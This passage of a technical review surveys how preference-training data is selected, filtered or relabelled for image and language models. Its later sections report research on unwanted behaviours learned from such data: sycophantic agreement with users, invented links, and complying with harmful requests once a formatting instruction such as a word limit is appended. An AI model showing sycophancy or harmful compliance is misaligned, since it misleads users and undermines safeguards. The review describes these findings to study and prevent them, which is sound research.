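Pair C, the highest-ranked of the three invented pairs, would teach a model to prefer the image with the much lower PickScore. Either PickScore is wrong about the pair or the user clicked on the wrong image. Yang and colleagues list flipped labels among the kinds of noise FiFA is meant to handle, but selecting pairs by absolute margin does not remove them.

Pairs whose human labels contradict PickScore may be rare among those with wide margins. If PickScore, multiplied by 100, followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, people would disagree with it on only about one in 150 pairs with a margin of 5. But if 5% of users clicked without regard to the images, about 5% of the labels would contradict PickScore even at the widest margins, and FiFA would keep those pairs. The FiFA paper doesn't report how many of its 5,000 pairs have a negative margin. In Deng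 and colleagues' experiments with text, training on pairs with strongly negative external margins did serious harm.

A signed margin would rank these pairs at the bottom with no extra computation. But it would also remove pairs where the person was right and PickScore was wrong, so the selected data would agree even more closely with PickScore.

Yang and colleagues tested a different remedy in an appendix, though for another purpose. They mixed the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for swapped labels, weighting the swapped loss by σ(−m/0.01), where m is the signed PickScore margin before multiplication by 100. For pair C, m is −0.05 and the weight is σ(5), or 0.993, so the model would train almost entirely on the reversed label. FiFA still beat the full data and random selection under this loss, so its advantage doesn't depend on the standard loss. They did not compare absolute with signed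 margins, which would have shown how much the contradictory pairs matter.

### Easy pairs first

A method can also save pairs with small margins for later in training instead of discarding them. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) do this in *Curriculum-DPO++*, using images that the model generates itself. For two of their three datasets, they generated 500 images per prompt, scored them with a reward model and divided the possible pairs into five groups by the gap in score. Training starts with the widest gaps and adds another group every 400 steps, so it uses all five from step 1,600 to step 10,000. They exclude only pairs whose gap is below a set minimum, because those scores are too close to tell which image is better.

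The "++" in the name refers to a second change, which increases the number of trainable layers and the size of the LoRA matrices during training so that a large model doesn't overfit to the easy pairs at the start. Which change helped more depended on the test. On one set of prompts, Stable Diffusion's aesthetic score was 5.62 after ordinary DPO, 5.71 with ordered pairs and 5.89 with both changes. On another set, the scores were 5.71, 5.82 and 5.83, so ordering the pairs accounted for most of the improvement.

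Ordering seemed to reduce the number of images needed. The earlier version without a growing model did about as well as ordinary DPO while using a tenth as many images per prompt. However, in each experiment the same reward model ranked the images and evaluated the results, and the reported win rates also come from reward models. There was no human study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for FiFA.

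### Better on every dimension

Xu and colleagues exclude image pairs whose preferences conflict across dimensions such as composition, quality and fidelity. They trained a model to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, grouped by dimension, and they score each dimension as a weighted sum of its "yes" answers. They keep a pair only if one image scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

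Their one controlled test of this rule used videos. They trained a video generator, CogVideoX-5B, once on about 5,000 pairs chosen by total score alone and once on about 5,000 that also satisfied the rule. In the first set, 28% of the pairs broke the rule. Selecting by total score alone raised the total score from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697. With the rule, the total rose to 4.57 and the prompt score to 1.766. The amount of movement in the videos fell in both cases, though less with the rule. They used VisionReward both to choose the pairs and to score the videos.

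A stricter version, in which Xu and colleagues required the winner to be at least as good on every question, did worse. Its total was 4.51, about the same as without any rule. Requiring agreement on too many details probably excludes many useful pairs because of trivial differences or mistaken answers.

A still-image experiment compared 760,000 pairs of new SDXL images that satisfied the rule with 770,000 new pairs chosen by HPSv2 and 780,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The resulting PickScores were 22.61, 22.58 and 22.45, respectively. The two new sets differed by only 0.03 but beat Pick-a-Pic by at least 0.13, so most of the gain seems to come from new images and labels. The 0.03 difference combines the effects of the rule and the reward model. On HPSv2's own measure, the pairs chosen by HPSv2 did best.

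### Filtering with questions

*OSPO* deliberately creates rejected images by altering the prompt. Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, writes a prompt and up to three altered versions, then adds matching background detail to each. For example, an altered version of "a red cup beside a blue plate" might make the cup green. Janus-Pro then generates the preferred image from the original prompt and the rejected one from an altered version.

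The generator's images don't always match its prompts, so the model checks them by turning the original prompt into yes-or-no questions. It drops a pair if the preferred image scores below 0.6 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, or if the rejected image passes every question. For example, it would drop a pair if the generator mistakenly drew a red cup for the green-cup prompt, because the rejected image would then match the original prompt. For each prompt, the method keeps the remaining pair with the best preferred image.

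The paper tested both steps separately on a 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro model. "Attributes" is the score for colours, shapes and textures on the benchmark T2I-CompBench++:

| Training pairs | Attributes, detailed prompts | GenEval, detailed prompts | Attributes, short prompts | GenEval, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.418 | 0.796 | 0.418 | 0.796 |
| All new pairs | 0.716 | 0.813 | 0.618 | 0.816 |
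| Filtered | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.549 | 0.814 |
| Best pair per prompt | 0.724 | 0.805 | 0.627 | 0.814 |
| Filtered, then best pair | 0.756 | 0.831 | 0.641 | 0.823 |

With detailed prompts, the new pairs and the new loss raised the attribute score by 0.298, and the two selection steps added 0.040. On GenEval, the new pairs and loss added 0.017, and the selection steps added 0.018. Filtering alone lowered the attribute score when the prompts were short, so checking the pairs doesn't always help. The benchmarks don't use Janus-Pro's own answers as scores, so the results are less circular than the previous two. But the training prompts resemble those of T2I-CompBench++, so GenEval is the better test of general improvement.

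The loss also mattered. *OSPO* gives extra weight to the parts of the image that show the objects and adds a term for imitating the preferred image. Without the imitation term, the same pairs gave a GenEval score of 0.794, no better than before training. The whole process took 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Asking questions about the images and choosing the pairs took 6.5 of those hours, and training on the pairs took less than 2.

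### Correcting labels without dropping pairs

Pham and colleagues keep every pair and correct the loss. In their setting, people have labelled a random quarter of the pairs, and a vision-language model has labelled all of them. The model's errors are systematic. For instance, Qwen2.5-VL gives less weight to photographic realism than people do. Training on a mixture of human and model labels would pass this bias on.

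The DeDPO method keeps the model's label q for pairs without a human label. For the others, it replaces q with q + 4(z − q), where z is the human label and 4 is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. If four similar pairs each have a q of 0.7 and people would label them all 1, the three unlabelled pairs keep a target of 0.7 and the labelled one gets 0.7 + 4 × 0.3, or 1.9. The average target is (3 × 0.7 + 1.9)/4 = 1, which matches the human answer. If that answer were 0, the labelled pair would get −2.1 and the average would be 0.

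With a quarter of the human labels, DeDPO performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone. This reduces annotation but not training time, because the model still trains on the whole pool. The guarantee requires the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample. If people labelled only the pairs with wide margins, the correction would reflect the automatic labeller's errors on clear cases and could be wrong for close ones. The theory also assumes that the automatic labeller did not learn from the preference labels used in training, so PickScore could not replace the vision-language model on Pick-a-Pic.

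## Can selection remove unwanted behaviour learned from preference data?

Preference pairs can teach a model things that the people who collected them never intended. The model may become sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. It may comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, or get worse at mathematics and programming. If a small share of the pairs caused the change, a developer could find those pairs, drop them and train again. This has worked for some behaviours, mostly those involving refusals, and failed for others.

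### How a slight bias grows

Some unwanted behaviour starts with the annotators. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Voters there often preferred toxic content to a refusal.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that much smaller biases can matter too. Suppose that annotators prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false claim over one that corrects it 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is then 0.1 higher. The ideal model weights each output by e^(r/β), so with β = 0.1 the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed with the claim 40% of the time before training would agree 64% of the time afterwards. One that agreed only 1% of the time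 would reach just 2.7%, so the bias has the most effect where the model was already unsure.

This example gives every agreeing answer the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training increases a behaviour exactly when the outputs that show it have a higher average e^(r/β) than those that don't. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can therefore make training increase agreement, even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

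### What an average hides

A change in behaviour on only a few kinds of prompt barely affects a model's win rate. If a model gets worse on 8 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, its win rate falls by at most 1 point, which is within the standard error.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives examples of unwanted behaviour learned from Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs made for the open OLMo models. Training with DPO on Dolci raised models' general scores but made them more likely to answer harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. Average sycophancy hardly changed, but the trained model flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also gave more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. A judge model that cannot open links might well rate them as helpful.

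### Tracing a behaviour to its pairs

OLMo 2 7B acquired a weakness during DPO. Both before and after DPO, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the model still refused before DPO but complied 95% of the time afterwards. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced the change to particular preference pairs.

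They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests, added formatting instructions, and kept the 150 cases in which only the DPO version complied, and only when the instruction was present. They then ran each version's response through the earlier model and averaged the activations at one layer over the text. Write a(p, y) for this average with prompt p and response y. The behaviour vector v and the vector d for a preference pair are

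$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(p_i, y_i^{\mathrm{after}}) - a(p_i, y_i^{\mathrm{before}})\big], \qquad d = a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l).$$

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between v and d. It is high when the preferred response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's new responses differ from its old ones. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added v to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one.

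In the five pairs the probe scored highest, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs it was the other way round, so training on the dataset reinforced both compliance and refusal. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, 8% of the 378,000, and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses on 120 test prompts by 63%. This was a larger reduction than from using a version of LESS adapted to DPO, or from having GPT-5-mini rank pairs by the difference in toxicity between the two responses. At the smallest number of removals tested, though, both alternatives reduced harmful responses more than the probe did.

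Scoring the pool with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which by the paper's description took about 3.2 million sampled responses. The gradient method used the same prompts, but the judge needed only a definition of toxicity.

Swapping the labels of the 30,000 pairs instead of dropping them cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Swapping reverses a bad pair's effect, whereas dropping the pair only removes it, so the result suggests that many of these labels were wrong. Both dropping and swapping made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

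The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, so it is much less targeted than the other two cuts.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The same approach failed on sycophancy in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). Blank, Ying and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, challenging each answer with 11 remarks that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it.

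Almost nothing in the preference pairs looks like a cause of the model wrongly agreeing with users. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gives in. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore don't visibly reward agreement, whereas in Shapira and colleagues' account they would.

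The trained model's sycophancy depended heavily on which models had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on responses from other combinations of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A model trained on the original Qwen pairs alone had a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing all the labels in those pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%.

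The effect seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. Six other losses that train on this contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase.

Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs with a probe for sycophancy. Removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce the behaviour. They also tried to select for sycophancy, using a method that favours pairs where a system prompt describing the behaviour makes the preferred response more likely. With OLMo's training settings, the top 25,000 pairs produced no more sycophancy than a random 25,000.

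This was not an exact repeat of Xiao and Aranguri's method. According to the formula in the paper, the behaviour vector takes the activations for its two responses from different models, one before DPO and one after. The vector therefore includes general changes to the network, which could have spoiled the ranking. But the best evidence, which doesn't depend on any ranking, is that about 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to make a model as sycophantic as the one trained on the full dataset.

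### A few pairs or all of them

Suppose that 100,000 pairs push a model towards some behaviour by 1,000 units in total. If 1,000 of the pairs contribute one unit each, a good ranking will put them at the top, and removing them ends the behaviour. If every pair contributes 0.01 units, a ranking cannot separate them, and removing any 30,000 leaves 700 units. If 600 units are enough for the full effect, the behaviour will be as strong as before.

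In the second case, a developer has to change how the pairs are made. Blank and colleagues suggest generating the two responses in each pair with models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by having a judge pick responses from a large group of models. Tülu 3's developers used such a group, and their DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy.

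Rosser and Lee saw a similar divide in supervised fine-tuning in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest for it by judges, probes, activations or gradients. Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering reduced clearly more than random removal did. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less.

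The methods did find the cause of unwanted behaviour when researchers had planted it. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing half of the mixture at random lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. The rate fell to 2.7% when a probe was used to choose which examples to remove, and to zero when a judge was used.

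Training on coding problems alone also brought out the other behaviours to some degree, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of them earlier, as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out together. If so, no subset of the fine-tuning data is responsible for them. Their experiments used small adapters and 1% of the original dataset, so a full training run might give different results.

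### Describing the pairs before training

A developer may not know which behaviour to look for. For each preference pair, Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder represents each pair with about four of 32 features, and a language model names the features. They then use a regression to estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

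This method showed that LMArena voters dislike refusals. The preference is reversed in Anthropic's HH dataset, where engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels.

They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not change significantly. They didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave. The method is also unlikely to find pairs that reward wrong answers, because text embeddings represent correctness poorly.

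*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the source of Goodfire's examples from Dolci, also uses sparse-autoencoder features to find what separates preferred from rejected responses. It compares filtering with three other remedies. Two of them bring out the unwanted trait during training, one by asking for it in the prompt and the other by shifting the model's activations towards it, so that the model doesn't learn it as a default. The third subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

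To test the remedies, Goodfire planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts. Filtering, which here removed single tokens rather than whole pairs, was less reliable than the other remedies for broad traits. On the original Dolci data, Goodfire reports that its interventions prevented the loss of refusals but only partly reduced the invented links and did not fully remove the flattery about physics.

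### Screening with a description of the trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that takes a trait's name and a short definition, then writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two cases. The method then scores each fine-tuning example by how far it would push the model along this vector.

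Anthropic tested the scores on a million real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples for sycophancy, hallucination or "evil" showed more of that trait than models trained on random examples, and models trained on the lowest-scoring examples usually showed less. This was true even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples that scored highly for sycophancy were requests for romantic role-play, which few people would think to remove.

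The experiment shows the effect of training a model on a concentrated set of such examples, but not that deleting them from a large dataset would prevent the trait. Rosser and Lee's results give reason to doubt that it would.

A stricter approach is to keep only the safest examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple vector scores approximate an example's influence on a concept and can filter data competitively while running about 20 times faster. It reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on the 5% of Open Assistant examples with the safest scores made the model as capable as training on the full data did, with a substantially lower score for "evil". The smaller dataset also means much less training, which could by itself limit the harm.

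### Keeping old skills

The alignment tax is the loss of earlier skills during preference training. This loss depends less on what a preference pair teaches than on how much training on it disturbs the model's parameters. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) describe a selection method called BALIGN in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. It gives each pair three risk scores and keeps the pairs with the lowest total.

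The first score uses the reference model's average log-probability per token for the preferred response, minus that for the rejected one. For a difference m, the risk is

$$\alpha \max(0,-m) + (1-\alpha)\max(0,m).$$

With α = 0.25, the value for the Llama model, a difference of 1 has a risk of 0.75 and a difference of −1 a risk of 0.25. The reasoning is that the model has little left to learn from a pair it already orders correctly, while a pair it orders wrongly requires a large change. The second score rises with the difference in length between the responses, because length alone can dominate the implicit margin. The third measures how similar the pair's vocabulary is to that of a sample of general test material. Kim and colleagues argue that training on pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary changes different parameters from those the old skills depend on.

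To test each score, the HH data was split into fifths by that score and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on each fifth separately. With the first score, general skills fell by 0.1 points after training on the lowest-risk fifth and by 3.5 points after training on the highest-risk fifth. The difference was smaller with the length score (0.4 against 2.2 points). Vocabulary had no consistent effect on forgetting, but the model learned the preferences better from the least similar pairs.

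The main experiments used 5% of the pairs. General skill is an average over five benchmarks, and preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher log-probability. The results for Llama on the harmlessness data were:

| Training pairs | General skill | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.86 | 45.25 |
| All | 71.44 | 53.92 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
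| BALIGN, 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Most of the protection here came from training on fewer pairs. The model lost 5.4 points of general skill when trained on the full data, 1.1 with the random subset and 0.9 with BALIGN's subset. BALIGN's main advantage over random selection was that the model learned the preferences better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BALIGN also led to a smaller loss of general skill than random selection (0.1 points against 0.7). Across both models and both halves of HH, it preserved more general skill than any of the other selection methods, including LESS, Selective DPO and BeeS, and ranked first or second in preference accuracy.

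However, high accuracy on HH can be undesirable. Movva and colleagues found that HH annotators mark down responses that express uncertainty, so a model that learns their preferences more faithfully may also become more overconfident.

### Adding pairs without a winner

Preference training can also pick up irrelevant cues, such as length or emojis, that happen to go with the preferred responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, counteract this by adding ties to the data. A tie consists of two responses that are equally good and differ only in the cue, and either one is labelled the winner with equal chance. If m is the implicit margin times β, the average loss is

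$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin m is 0, and rises to 1.127 at a margin of 2 in either direction. Training on a tie therefore moves the two responses' rewards closer together. The gradient with respect to m is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie contributes nothing to the update when the model already gives both responses the same reward.

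Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then select the ties to which it gives the largest absolute margins. A large margin on a tie can come only from the cue, whereas on an ordinary pair it may mean that the model has learned a real preference. Calculating influence functions instead takes far more work and did no better overall.

In one test, researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs in which the safe response was always preferred and usually had more emojis. They made ties by pairing safe responses with copies that had the emojis deleted. They then tested the model on pairs in which the safe response usually had fewer emojis. The model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ties. In a second test, on choosing hotels, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

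The researchers had planted these cues and knew how to change them without affecting anything else. Removing flattery from a real answer without changing the answer's quality is harder. In OLMo 3's data, nobody has found a cue for sycophancy that could be edited.

### What has to be known in advance

| Work | What the developer must know | What changes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Aranguri | Prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a trained model that already shows it | Pairs dropped or relabelled |
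| Movva and colleagues | Which of the discovered features are unwanted | Pairs relabelled |
| Anthropic | A description of the trait | Fine-tuning examples flagged |
| Blank and colleagues | How strongly each model that writes responses shows the behaviour | Responses come from other models |
| Kim and colleagues | Which skills to preserve | Only low-risk pairs kept |
| Moya and colleagues | The irrelevant cue, and how to change it alone | Ties added |

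Most of these methods require someone to identify the problem first. So do FiFA's prompt ratings, which may have reduced harmful images because the instructions named sexual content as something to avoid. Feature-based methods can find problems nobody would have tested for. In Dolci, Goodfire found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene, while the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically.

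Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them in advance, by comparing the changes in a model's answers to random prompts with the vectors for random training pairs. Two of the resulting clusters contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. The matching training pairs favoured compliance in one cluster but refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned, in the other. The researchers don't claim that this technique alone would have found the weakness to formatting instructions.
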